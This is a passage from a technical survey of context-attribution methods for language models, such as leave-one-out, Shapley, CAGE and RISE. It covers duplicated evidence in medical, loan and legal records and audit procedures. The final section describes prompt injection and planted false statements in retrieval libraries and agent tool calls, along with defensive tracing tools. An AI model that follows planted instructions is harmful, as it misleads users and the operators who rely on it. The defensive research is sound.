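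The combined score also depends on removal, because the lost share comes from deleting passages. It is less sensitive to wording because it measures whether the answer is correct, but a passage would still score as unnecessary if another passage repeated it.

### Whether the low score is wrong

As a measure of whether the text was necessary, G's score of 0.1 is right, because the model recommends the same dose without it. A score that was still 3 would misrepresent this model's behaviour. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage's score should stay the same after the model learns its content, but this is a strange requirement for a measure of the model's behaviour, since fine-tuning has changed the model. Low rank agreement is therefore weak evidence that a method has measured necessity incorrectly.

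People can misread these scores. Suppose the hospital withdraws guideline G because its recommended dose is out of date. An auditor who sees a score of 0.1 might conclude that G did not influence past recommendations. But the model may keep using the old dose from memory after the hospital deletes G. The score correctly describes how necessary the passage is to the answer, but not how much the answer depends on the dose stated there.

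A model is much less likely to be answering from memory when it had no chance to learn the fact in training. If note A scores zero, the auditor should look for another record of the patient's allergy before suspecting the training data.

### When the model writes the fact down

A model can also copy a fact from its context into its own reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each new token depends on this reasoning as well as on the prompt. Suppose the context contains only note A and passage C, and the model first writes, "The patient cannot take penicillin." An analyst who removes A but keeps this sentence may find that the recommendation is almost as probable as before. The score for A is then close to zero, even though the model got the information in that sentence from A.

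The same thing happens in long conversations. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call it provenance collapse in *Tokengeist*. In one of their examples, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. This claim rests on the customer's health reason and an insurance record, which the assistant had combined in an earlier message. Scoring the whole conversation at once gave the most credit to a booking cancellation notice that did not mention insurance.

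Tang and colleagues instead find the earlier messages that most influenced the claim, then trace each of those messages back in the same way until they reach something the model did not write. On a set of long airline and retail conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over two attention-based methods and four models. Language models prepared the reference answers, so the figures measure agreement with a judgement about where the information came from and do not directly measure what the tested model used.

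### Following influence through generated text

CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced, combines all the routes from the prompt to the answer:

1. Use an existing attribution method to score the influence of every earlier sentence on each sentence the model wrote.
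2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide the scores for each generated sentence by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. For every route from a prompt sentence to the answer, multiply the weights along the route. Add up the results for all the routes that start from the same prompt sentence.

Suppose the model writes two sentences of reasoning before its recommendation. Each row of the table shows where the influence on one generated sentence came from. The numbers are invented.

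| Generated sentence | Note A (allergy) | Passage C (kidneys) | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Avoid penicillin | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 2: Reduce the dose | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Recommendation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The allergy (A) influenced the recommendation more than C did when indirect routes are counted, although C's direct influence is three times as large, at 0.15 compared with 0.05. A's influence through sentence 1 adds 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, and its influence through sentence 1 and then sentence 2 adds 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.054, which brings its total to 0.554. The same calculation for C gives 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.006 = 0.446.

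For longer texts, a matrix formula does all of this at once. If W contains the weights, the total influences are

W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. W covers routes with one step, W² covers routes with two steps, and so on. The sum ends because influence only runs forward through the text.

CAGE does not solve the problem of copies within the prompt. If the context also contains note B and the weights come from removing one unit at a time, A and B both score zero for sentence 1. Passage C, about the patient's kidneys, might score 0.1 because of a small change in wording. Dividing by the total turns that 0.1 into 1, so the graph traces the sentence about penicillin entirely to passage C.

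The same rule assigns no weight to the model's memory. The weights for each generated sentence always add up to 1, so the totals for the prompt sentences do too, even if most of the answer came from training. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a simplified model of influence and do not claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation.

### How well the graphs performed

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test inserted "Unrelated sentence." among the sentences of arithmetic word problems and measured the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons and slightly worse in the other three. When the weights came from blanking out sentences, CAGE raised the average fraction from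 0.23 to 0.43. The best result for any method was 0.635, so many relevant sentences still received too much or too little credit.

In a second set of tests, the researchers blanked out prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the data. One of the two measures is called RISE but is unrelated to the RISE score. These tests also rely on removal, but the circularity matters less because each comparison used the same attribution method with and without the graph. None of the tests checked whether CAGE could detect copies or model memory.

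Discarding negative scores removes passages that counted against the answer from the graph. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative scores and leaving the weights unnormalised, but the totals could grow very large or cancel out, and performance fell. *DeltaTrace* (2026) follows changes backwards through the model's own operations, so it can show both support and opposition across the reasoning and the answer together.

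### What further checks can establish

A no-context baseline shows whether the model could have produced the answer from memory, but only if it tests for the right fact. With an empty context, the model has no information about the patient's kidneys and so no reason to reduce the dose, even if it has memorized guideline G. The auditor should instead ask about the guideline directly, or remove every copy of G and keep the patient's records. If the model still gives the recommended dose, its original answer could have come from memory, but it may have used the guideline's text when that was in the context.

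Replacing the fact with a false value throughout the context, as in *Cited but Unused*, gives stronger evidence that the answer can depend on the text, at least in the altered prompt. Brink and colleagues object that such tests don't separate which source the model uses from how it resolves a contradiction. A model might read the dose from G when G agrees with its memory, and ignore G when the two conflict.

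Instructions also affect the result. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that a model told to answer "based on this document" should follow the changed text, whereas one told to use its own knowledge should not, so the auditor should keep the original instructions. Models are also less likely to follow a change when they learned the original fact firmly. Examining the model's internals during a conflict may not show whether the answer came from the context or from memory, because *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that attention heads can switch between promoting one and promoting the other when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

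For written reasoning, the auditor can either keep the original text or let the model write a new version. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text, removes one sentence at a time from the prompt or the reasoning, and measures the effect on every later sentence. This explains the reasoning the user saw, and the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of sentences. But it does not show what the model would have written if the removed sentence had never been there.

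To regenerate the reasoning in the running example, the auditor would remove both allergy notes, have the model reason and answer again many times, and compare how often it recommends penicillin with and without the notes. The model's answers vary by chance, so this check requires several runs and much more computation. If the recommendation changes after regeneration, but the original recommendation stays probable when the original reasoning is left in place, the notes probably affected the answer through the model's written reasoning.

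Regeneration is harder to interpret in a long conversation, because a new reply may not fit what the user said next. Tang and colleagues used Llama to rewrite the assistant's messages in conversations that another model had produced. Although they removed nothing from the context, the full chain of evidence survived for only 398 of 3,099 claims in the airline and retail conversations.

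## Auditing medical, credit and public decisions

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to grant a loan. The applicant's file mentions a past bankruptcy twice, in the credit report and in a caseworker's summary. It mentions once that she started her job three months ago. The model recommends refusal. Removing both mentions of the bankruptcy would lower the log-probability of that recommendation by 5, and removing the job's start date would lower it by 2.

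Removing one unit at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 2. Dividing each score by the total, as RISE does, attributes the decision entirely to the employment date. An auditor who treats these scores as reasons will tell the applicant that her job was too new. She may wait a year and apply again, only for the bank to refuse her because of the bankruptcy.

Copies can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an anonymous caller tells a benefits office that a claimant has an undeclared partner, and staff paste the report into five case notes. A method that scores each note by itself gives all five a high score, so they look like five witnesses to a reviewer. Shapley values give each note a fifth of the credit, but the reviewer still sees five supporting notes. Neither set of scores shows that all five notes came from one phone call.

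An outdated record can also look harmless when another record repeats it. Suppose a hospital letter from March lists a patient's kidney function as normal. Kidney function has since declined, but in June a doctor copied the March result into a new note, and the model recommends a full dose. Removing the March letter doesn't change the recommendation because the June note contains the same result. If the hospital deletes only the letter, the model will keep recommending the full dose, and the June date will make the old result look current.

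### How much of a patient record is copied

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes about nearly 2 million patients of Penn Medicine, an American health system. They moved a ten-word window through each note and marked its ten words as duplicated if the same sequence had already appeared in that patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicated.

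The share of repeated text rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those written in 2020. Part of this rise may come from the method, because the collection began in 2015 and text copied from a 2014 note would have counted as new. The method also missed paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher than 50.1%. That figure counts words, including template text, and does not measure how often the facts behind a decision are repeated.

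About 54% of the duplicated text came from the same author and 46% from someone else. When a passage had appeared in several earlier notes, Steinkamp and colleagues assumed that the author had copied the most recent one. They acknowledge that this is an imperfect way to identify the source.

Copying also spreads mistakes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied 60,127 progress notes from an intensive care unit. The share of copied text in notes by residents (doctors in training) rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. One reviewer compared the copied text in 173 residents' notes with medication records, test results and other primary data.

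| Type of error in copied text | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something that had happened | 320 | 61% |
| Described something different from what had happened | 143 | 28% |
| Had been true but was out of date | 58 | 11% |

The reviewer found errors in 86% of the notes. According to one copied sentence, a patient's oxygen measurement had improved and the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, but the measurement had since worsened and the team had restarted the drug. Notes with more copied text tended to have more outdated statements, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The other two types of error showed no such relationship, so copying may not have caused all of these errors. Even so, there was about one outdated statement for every three notes, enough to justify routine checks by an auditor.

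*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that software should give less weight to heavily duplicated notes, or decline to produce a result from them. Giving less weight to a repeated fact such as an allergy would be risky. Steinkamp and colleagues point out that some information stays true and relevant for years, and that clinicians keep it visible by copying it into the latest note. A statement may therefore recur because it is important, because it is in a template, or because nobody has corrected it.

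Newer documentation tools might reduce the problem. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied text in emergency department notes that doctors wrote with AI assistance, but it did not check whether those notes were accurate. Existing records will also contain copied text for years.

### Attribution studies on legal and financial inputs

In *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, Elganayni and Saleh (2026) applied context attribution to 1,116 questions about judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They retrieved ten passages for each question and had Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B write answers. They then scored the passages with C-LIME, a method from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Like ContextCite, C-LIME fits a linear formula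 to the effects of removing parts of the context, but it removes only a few parts at a time.

The scores from the two models had a rank correlation of only 0.480. Some disagreement is expected because each model wrote its own answer, but an auditor can't use one model's scores to explain another model's decision.

Elganayni and Saleh then used the scores to train a small model to choose better passages. Ranking 50 candidates by their similarity to the question put the paragraphs that legal experts cited at an average position of 37.4, worse than the 25.5 expected from random order. The trained model raised their average position to about 11 or 12. The share of cited sentences that their sources supported rose from 74.8% to 79.8% for Mistral and from 72.8% to 75.5% for Llama. Software judged this support, and no lawyer checked whether the answers had become more useful.

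The study did not examine copies. C-LIME removed at most two passages at once, so if three passages stated the same legal principle, at least one always remained. All three could then score near zero even if the answer depended on that principle. This matters in case law, where courts often restate principles from earlier judgments.

Auditing a legal decision also requires knowing which law applied, which attribution scores cannot show. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a legal system should identify the statute, amendment or ruling that gave a text its force, and that explaining a model's behaviour does not do this. If the context contains an old and a new version of a benefits rule, attribution might show that the model relied on the old one, but the auditor still has to establish which version was in force on the date of the decision.

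*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. It presented the same facts in different formats, such as a list of fields ("age: 32") or a sentence about "a 32-year-old". The format affected both the accuracy of the decisions and how much they differed between men and women. When the applications were in JSON, a common data format, none of the models outperformed a simple logistic regression. An auditor who reformats an application may therefore get a different decision from the one being audited.

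Attribution could also expose a cause that is not a legitimate reason for a decision. For example, the scores might show that a loan's identification number influenced a refusal, though it should have no bearing on whether the applicant can repay. A plausible explanation based on the applicant's income could conceal that influence. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) raises a similar concern about using language models to turn numerical scores into written credit explanations. A fluent explanation with no basis in the data may persuade people more than the correct one.

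*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* explains another model's classifications of medical text by having GPT-4o mask words. This differs from explaining a generated recommendation, which can combine several facts from a patient's record and word the same advice in many ways.

### What the law asks for

None of the main EU and US rules on explaining medical, credit and public decisions requires an organisation to calculate how much each input affected the result. Their requirements differ, and only some include evidence about what the model did.

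Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that score credit or assess eligibility for public benefits. Software that recommends antibiotics would more likely count as high-risk under the EU's rules for medical devices, so Article 86 would probably not cover it.

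The Act's main duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear whether the amendment also postponed Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the duties on developers but applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

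The EU Court of Justice gave a more detailed standard in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that data protection law entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

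An auditor can get this information by changing a fact and running the model again, but must change every copy of the fact. If the auditor corrects the bankruptcy in the credit report but not in the caseworker's summary, the model may still recommend refusal, and the customer will get a misleading explanation. The right applies to automated decisions, so it may not cover a recommendation that a loan officer properly reviews before deciding.

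US credit law comes closest to requiring a causal claim. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. A notice that cited the new job and omitted the bankruptcy would fail this standard.

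The rule does not prescribe an attribution method for language models. For conventional credit scores, the commentary allows several ways to choose the reasons, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average. This comparison treats bankruptcy as one factor no matter how many pages mention it, so it fits the fact-level view better than separate scores for each passage do.

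The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, addresses a different question, namely which software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The guidance recommends describing the software's inputs and logic in plain language and pointing out missing or unusual patient data.

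A doctor could review the antibiotic recommendation by reading either allergy note and the relevant treatment guideline, even if nobody knew which note the model had used. Showing the supporting text may therefore help meet the FDA's condition without causal attribution. But a lender could not learn from the supporting text whether the reasons in a refusal notice were the actual reasons for the refusal.

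### Auditing the antibiotic recommendation

The same few tests can support all of these explanations. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* used similar tests to examine a model's predictions for 125 countries. The researchers removed one block of information at a time, replaced some values with very different ones, and compared the results with predictions based on the country's name alone. But when they changed a country's GDP per capita, they left its other economic indicators unchanged, so the prompt still contained indirect evidence of the true value. An auditor has to look for this kind of indirect evidence as well as exact copies.

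For the running example, with allergy notes A and B and kidney passage C, the audit would go as follows:

1. Save the exact context and settings. This includes system instructions, earlier turns, file names, the order and format of the units, the model version, the sampling settings and the answer.
2. Group the copies. Write down the fact as a sentence, then search the whole context for other statements of it, including in titles and drug lists. Find out where each statement came from.
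3. Remove each unit separately and record the fall in the answer's log-probability.
4. Remove each group of copies together and record the fall again.
5. Change the fact in every copy to a plausible alternative, such as an allergy to sulfa drugs, and have the model write new answers.
6. Ask the doctor's question without the patient's record.
7. Repeat every test that involves writing a new answer, and run the original context just as many times for comparison.

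The table gives one possible set of results. The drops in log-probability come from the running example, and the counts from 20 runs are also invented.

| Step | Result | What the auditor can write |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the context | The saved input gives the original answer a log-probability of −1 | The model gave this answer to this input, and the answer was a likely one. |
| 2. Group the copies | Software logs show that the author of B pasted the allergy from A | The record states the allergy twice, but both statements come from one source. |
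| 3. Remove each unit | Drops of 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C | Neither allergy note was necessary while the other was present. The answer became much less likely without the kidney passage. |
| 4. Remove each group | A drop of 6 for A and B together | The answer depended on the recorded allergy. |
| 5. Change every copy | The model recommends penicillin in 18 of 20 runs | The choice of drug depended on which allergy the notes named. |
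| 6. Test without context | The model recommends penicillin in 16 of 20 runs | The model does not usually avoid penicillin when it has no patient record. |
| 7. Repeat the original | The model recommends penicillin in 0 of 20 runs | The model avoided penicillin in every repeat run with the original record. |

An accurate summary of these results would be "The recommendation depended on the patient's recorded penicillin allergy. The allergy appears in two notes, one copied from the other, and either note alone was enough to produce the recommendation." The results do not show which note the model used, whether the patient really has the allergy, or whether the antibiotic is a good choice.

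The hospital's software can help with the second step. Grattan and colleagues used records from Epic, a widely used system that classifies every character in a note as typed, copied or inserted with a template. That classification is much better evidence of whether B is independent than the similarity of the two texts, because two doctors who each asked the patient about allergies might write almost the same sentence.

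The third and fourth steps use log-probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Without them, the auditor has to compare the text of the original answer with that of new ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on news summaries. These scores had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with scores based on log-probability, so the auditor should state which kind they used. In a medical audit, it may be simpler to count how often the drug or the dose changes.

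Removing a passage can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to what the passage says. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that altered inputs may look unnatural and cause a model to refuse. If the model declines to name a drug once the allergy notes are gone, the log-probability of the original answer will fall, but this would not show that the notes had kept the model from recommending penicillin. The auditor should read the new answers and compare the effect with that of removing an unrelated passage of similar length.

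If removing both notes had caused no drop, the auditor should report only that the test found no dependence on the allergy, because the search might have missed a third statement, such as "rash after amoxicillin" (a type of penicillin). If the model still avoided penicillin after the auditor changed the notes to name sulfa drugs, it might be using a copy the search missed, or it might avoid penicillin for anyone with a drug allergy.

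Twenty runs are enough to detect large effects but not to rule out rare errors. If the model never recommends penicillin in those runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is still about 14%. Assuming the runs are independent, a model with that error rate would give 20 safe answers in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without an error.

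The same procedure can detect the harm from an outdated record. In the kidney example, the auditor would replace the normal result with the current one in both the March letter and the June note. If the model then recommends a lower dose, the auditor can write that the outdated result affected the recommendation and that the current result would probably have changed it. Removing both statements would be less useful, because the doctor needs to know what the model would have recommended with the correct information.

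Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that a developer auditing its own model could choose changes to the input that conceal undesirable behaviour. They suggest that someone else choose the changes, with a large enough budget to test the model thoroughly. The organisation being audited would still have to provide the complete saved context, because an outsider cannot group copies they have not seen.

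### Do attribution scores help people find errors?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company to compare explanations of news summaries. The explanations highlighted parts of the article in different colours according to each part's score. One version based the scores on log-probability, and another on the similarity between the original summary and new ones.

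| Question | Similarity version | Log-probability version |
|---|---|---|
| Which better explains how the model wrote the summary? | 57% | 35% |
| Which do you prefer? | 64% | 31% |

In the automated tests, the log-probability version performed well on every measure the researchers used, and they recommend it when log-probabilities are available. The participants also preferred C-LIME to a method based on Shapley values, although the two performed almost equally well in those tests. People's impression of an explanation can therefore differ from how well it predicts the model's behaviour.

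The study did not test whether highlighting helps people find mistakes. The researchers deliberately chose ten articles without obvious errors, and participants only judged the explanations. Most doctors, loan officers and benefits staff would also know less about language models than the participants did.

A more informative study would give doctors patient records and recommendations, and some of the recommendations would rely on a false or outdated fact. The fact would appear once in some records and several times in others. Different groups of doctors would see no scores, scores for separate notes, or scores for whole facts. The researchers would count the errors each group found, the correct recommendations it rejected, and the time it took. Records that repeat the fact would be especially informative, because scores for separate notes might be worse than no scores there. For example,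 if both allergy notes score zero and the kidney passage is highlighted, a doctor may spend her time checking the patient's kidneys instead of the allergy.

Asking the model to explain itself is easier but may be less accurate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had two models rank parts of an article by importance to the summary, then measured how quickly the summary changed or became less likely as they removed the highest-ranked parts. On one set of articles, the smaller model's own ranking scored only 9.5, compared with 18.9 for C-LIME. The larger model, DeepSeek-V3, came much closer on another set, scoring 13.5 compared with 14.1. This test favours methods that work by removing text, so it probably overstates their advantage.

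### Monitoring with RISE

Sengupta and colleagues suggest using RISE to monitor systems while they run, not just to audit individual decisions afterwards. They say it could detect retrieval collapse, where the retrieved passages mostly repeat one another; prompt drift, where instructions become inconsistent; and memory redundancy, where an agent's memory keeps storing the same state.

These are proposals. Sengupta and colleagues did not measure how often RISE would detect any of the three problems or how many false alarms it would raise. They also do not report an audit of a deployed system, and no one else appears to have published one using RISE.

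Repeated passages, as in retrieval collapse, could be difficult to detect from their raw contributions. If a search returns five copies of one passage, each copy gets a raw contribution of zero, but so would each of five different passages that the model ignored. Comparing the passages with one another would detect exact copies without running the model.

Limited access to model outputs is another obstacle. Sengupta and colleagues say that RISE needs only a system's inputs and outputs, but its default target is the next-token distribution, which commercial services may not provide in full. The team ran its experiments on open models partly because commercial services often do not provide the probabilities that the comparison methods need.

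A convincing test would start with logs from a working system and add known cases of each problem to the ordinary requests. It would then compare RISE's alarms with those of a simple duplicate detector and count the real problems each missed.

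## Tracing a harmful output to planted text

A security team often starts from an output it already knows to be harmful or false and has to find the passages that caused it. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou et al., 2025) calls this task context traceback. One of its examples is the Google search summary that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, which came from a joke comment on Reddit. Tracing can identify the comment as the cause, but it can't show that the commenter meant no harm. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) cites a Nikkei investigation that found papers by researchers at 14 universities containing hidden text that asked AI reviewers for praise.

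*PIShield* (2025), which proposes a detector for planted instructions, points out that tracing methods rely on an earlier step to establish that planted text influenced the output. That step might be a user's complaint, an automated fact-check or a developer's test.

### Why removing one passage clears them all

Suppose someone plants five passages in a hospital's document library, each giving the same false dose for a drug, and the search software puts all five into a context of 50 passages. The model gives the false dose with probability 0.9 if at least one of the five is present, and almost never otherwise. Removing one planted passage leaves four others, so the probability stays at 0.9 and leave-one-out gives all five a score of zero. A passage that wasn't planted would rank above them if removing it slightly changed the answer's wording.

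A doctor checking a recommendation needs only one passage that supports it, but an investigator needs to find every planted passage. If the investigator deletes only four of the five, the model still gives the false dose. Tracing methods therefore need high recall (the share of planted passages found) as well as high precision (the share of flagged passages that were planted).

Some recent tools still depend on removing one passage at a time. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) masks each candidate chunk in turn, has the model answer again, and then narrows the responsible chunk to a short span of characters. This gives very precise evidence when there is one planted passage, but in the hospital example, masking any single chunk would leave the false dose in place.

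### How TracLLM searches a long context

TracLLM looks for the K passages that contributed most to an output, where the investigator chooses K:

1. Split the context into passages, then keep halving it until there are more than K groups of passages.
2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the output.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Halve each remaining group and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group is a single passage.

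With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It then needs up to five more rounds with at most ten groups each. The whole search takes much less computation than scoring all 200 passages together.

Searching by group does not solve the problem of copies, because if the planted passages are in different groups, removing one group leaves the others in the context. The result therefore depends on how TracLLM scores the groups. It runs the search with three scores: the output's probability when the group is the only context, the leave-one-out score, and the Shapley value estimated from 20 random orders. TracLLM doubles the leave-one-out scores to make them comparable, then gives each passage the highest of its three scores. A passage that another method scores highly therefore keeps its high score even if its leave-one-out score is zero.

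TracLLM also changes the Shapley calculation by averaging only the highest 20% of a passage's contributions. In the hospital example, a planted passage raises the probability by 0.9 if it comes before the other four, and by nothing otherwise. It comes first in a fifth of the orders, so its ordinary Shapley value is 0.18. If it comes first in 4 of the 20 orders, its four highest contributions average 0.9, so TracLLM scores it 0.9. With ten copies, each would come first in about two orders and score about 0.45, compared with an ordinary Shapley value of 0.09.

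These scores no longer add up to the whole effect, since five passages scoring 0.9 each total 4.5. This suits an investigator, who wants every planted passage to stand out, though it would be a flaw in a method for dividing credit. When the researchers planted five false documents per question, this change raised the precision and recall of the Shapley version by up to 12 percentage points, from 0.78 to 0.90.

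Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases, when any one of them is enough to produce the output and when all of them are needed. Adding a group with no responsible passage never changes the output, so its Shapley value is zero. A group that contains one has a positive value, because it changes the output when added first (if any one is enough) or last (if all are needed). If there are at most K responsible passages, at most K groups can contain one, so the search never discards such a group.

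The proof requires exact Shapley values, but estimates from only a few random orders can be inaccurate when there are copies. With five copies and five orders, a given copy has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of never coming before the other four, in which case it scores zero. With 20 orders the chance is about 1%. This may explain why the precision of ordinary Shapley values on one dataset was 0.68 with five orders and 0.95 with 20. The proof also doesn't cover mixtures of the two cases, such as when someone plants two copies of a pair of passages that work only together.

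An investigator does not know in advance how many passages someone planted, so K may be too small. Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest deleting the K flagged passages, running the model again, and repeating the search on the remaining text if the output stays the same. With ten planted instructions, this process stopped after 2.11 searches on average and found 80% of the planted passages. The attacker's answer then appeared in 1% of cases, down from 79%. Some planted text therefore stayed in the context after the output had changed, so a change in one output does not show that the remaining text is harmless.

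### How well the methods find planted text

Both papers tested their methods on two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction. The researchers inserted one at five random places in documents of about 10,000 to 18,000 words. In knowledge corruption, the attacker plants false statements in a library. The researchers planted five such statements for each question in libraries of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, then retrieved 50 texts per question.

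The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one dataset of each kind. Every method flagged five passages, and HotpotQA had five planted passages, so precision and recall are equal on that dataset.

| Method | MuSiQue (instructions): precision | Recall | Seconds | HotpotQA (false statements): precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
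| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

Leave-one-out missed most of the planted text, as expected from the hospital example. Recall could not reach 1 on MuSiQue because an instruction spanning two passages counted as two. Judging from the figures, each document had about six planted passages, so flagging five could catch at most about 82% of them.

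On MuSiQue, TracLLM did no better than scoring each passage by giving it to the model alone, which was about 100 times faster. Sengupta and colleagues criticise this kind of score for rewarding repetition, but here that helps, because every high-scoring copy is another passage to delete. TracLLM has a clearer advantage with fewer planted passages. With a single planted instruction, its recall was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for scoring passages alone. When two planted instructions worked only together, its recall was 0.95, compared with 0.14 for the simpler method, because neither passage had much effect alone.

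Deleting the flagged passages is a more practical test. With three planted texts and five flagged passages, deletion cut the share of answers that matched the attacker's from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue and from 68% to 19% on HotpotQA. The 19% is close to the baseline, since the model gave the attacker's answer on HotpotQA 17% of the time even without an attack. But this test was easier than one with five planted texts would be, because two of the five flags could be wrong without missing a planted text.

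Asking a model which passages it used takes only a few seconds. On a set of search questions, GPT-4o identified them with a precision of 0.88. Precision fell to 0.50 when the planted text was also written to misdirect the citations, so an investigator should not rely on the model's own account.

### Tracing with attention

AttnTrace, which comes from an overlapping team at Pennsylvania State University, uses the attention weights between the context and the output instead of measuring the effect of each removal. Copies cause a problem here too. The weights that one attention head gives to the context add up to 1. If m tokens are identical as inputs to that head, they get equal weights, so none can exceed 1/m, or 0.2 for five exact copies. Wang, Geng and colleagues prove a more general bound for tokens that are similar but not identical. They also found that the highest weight on planted text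 fell as they added more of it while keeping the context the same length.

Their remedy is to score random parts of the context:

1. Select 40% of the passages at random and give them to the model with the original output.
2. Score each selected passage by the average attention to its five most-attended tokens. Using only these tokens reduces noise, because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops.
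3. Repeat this 30 times and average each passage's scores, counting zero whenever it was not selected.

In the hospital example, each selection of 20 passages contains two planted ones on average instead of five, so attention is split among fewer copies. The investigator doesn't need to know which passages are copies. On HotpotQA, AttnTrace missed about one planted passage for every four questions, while TracLLM missed about one per question.

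Commercial models do not reveal their attention weights, so Wang, Geng and colleagues used Llama to trace outputs from other models. For GPT-5, this method found 92% of the planted passages on MuSiQue when there were three instructions, and deleting the flagged passages reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. Llama's attention is only indirect evidence about GPT-5, but running GPT-5 again without the passages confirms their effect.

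AttnTrace also found the planted text in every successful attack when that text was designed to work while attracting little attention. However, each context in this test contained only one planted text, so the result does not cover an attacker who combines this technique with repetition.

Tracing can also help detect planted text. The detector DataSentinel raised a false alarm on every clean long document. When AttnTrace first selected three influential passages for it to check, false alarms fell to 6%, but the detector missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the type of attack.

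### Tracing users, libraries and agents

Finding the planted text may be only the first step towards finding who planted it. *PromptLocate* (2025) tested this with product reviews, where each review belongs to a user account, so identifying a contaminated review also identifies an account to investigate. Its method looks for planted instructions in the text itself rather than removing passages, so copies cannot hide one another. But Wang, Geng and colleagues found that about 93% of the tokens it flagged in long documents were clean, probably because its detector was not trained on long inputs. They also note that it is not designed to find false statements that contain no instruction.

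*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a newer method for retrieval systems, which had a true-positive rate above 90% for nearly all the models tested. With settings that balanced missed attacks against false alarms, the true-positive rate stayed above 80%, and the false-alarm rate for Phi-4-mini was just over 10%. If one answer in 1,000 involved an attack, a 10% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms for each real attack. A much smaller share of alarms would be false for an investigator who starts from an output already known to be harmful.

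An agent's harmful action may come several steps after it reads the planted text. *AgentTracer* (2026) tested its method on 100 logged attacks that averaged four tool calls each. The method located the point where the planted text entered in 94% of cases, compared with about 70% for two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw. This test did not measure whether the method could find every copy of the planted text.

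### What RISE can claim about injected instructions

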